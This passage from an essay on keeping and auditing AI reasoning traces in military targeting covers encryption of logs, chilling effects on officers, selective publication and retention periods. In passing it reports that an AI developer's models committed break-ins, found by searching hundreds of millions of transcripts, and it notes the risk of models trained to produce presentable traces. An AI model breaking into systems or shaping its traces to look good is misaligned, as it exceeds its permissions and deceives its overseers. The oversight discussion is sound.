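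A trace of 10,000 tokens is about 7,500 English words and takes half an hour to read, so reading a day's traces would take 500 hours. Nobody would read them all, and searches can miss things. Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models missed a group of stored transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no other cases as serious.

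Separate fields reduce this work. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' artificial incidents, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only that one. Investigators looking into the warehouse would likewise start with the target's file and read one trace.

Exposure of intelligence and plans is a more serious risk. The prompt already contains secrets, but a trace can add an assessment of them, such as reasons to trust one intercepted message more than another. An enemy who stole an archive of traces could read what the staff knew and doubted. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work by people and AI agents, advises storing hashes in permanent logs and keeping the sensitive content encrypted elsewhere. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event under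 its own key, so an auditor could receive the keys to three events out of a thousand. The protection fails if someone obtains the key from which the system derives the others.

Legal caution among staff is harder to measure. An officer who knows that the log records every trace he opens may decide not to open any, since a doubt he never saw is harder to hold against him. Others might use a tool that keeps no log. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and list the effect of audits on behaviour as a subject for future experiments. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends limits on who may see such logs and for what purposes they may use them. A military could bar supervisors from browsing traces for routine appraisals. It could also show the age of the database entry and the lack of imagery on the main screen, so that an officer would see them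 without opening the trace.

A ministry under criticism could also publish the careful-looking warehouse trace while withholding the prompt with the commander's remark. It could conveniently cite secrecy, and sometimes that reason would be genuine. In the Hawija case, officials advised that the ministry could show a close-up video of the strike once staff had removed operational data that might reveal how F-16s operate (Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025)). A rule could require any release of a trace to include the input, the searches and the screen record, with marks where staff have removed something. Sealed logs would let outsiders confirm that a withheld entry existed without reading it.

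Most of these drawbacks are reasons to restrict access to the traces, but deleting them would destroy evidence that nothing else can replace. The raw warehouse trace is the only proof that the model's reasoning included doubts about the label, which the summary left out. Without it, experts could not run a truncation test on the original text or recompute the internal values behind it. Anthropic was able to withdraw its first account of the break-ins because it still had the transcripts, and METR can now check the second account against them. Training models to produce presentable traces would make future traces less valuable, but that is no reason to destroy existing ones.

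Ezell and colleagues suggest that organisations set a default storage period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer one from the start where incidents could be severe. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that default, a trace from 1 March would be gone by early April, before soldiers found the flour in May. For advice that enters a target file, a military could count the storage period from the day of the attack and suspend deletion whenever someone alleges civilian harm.
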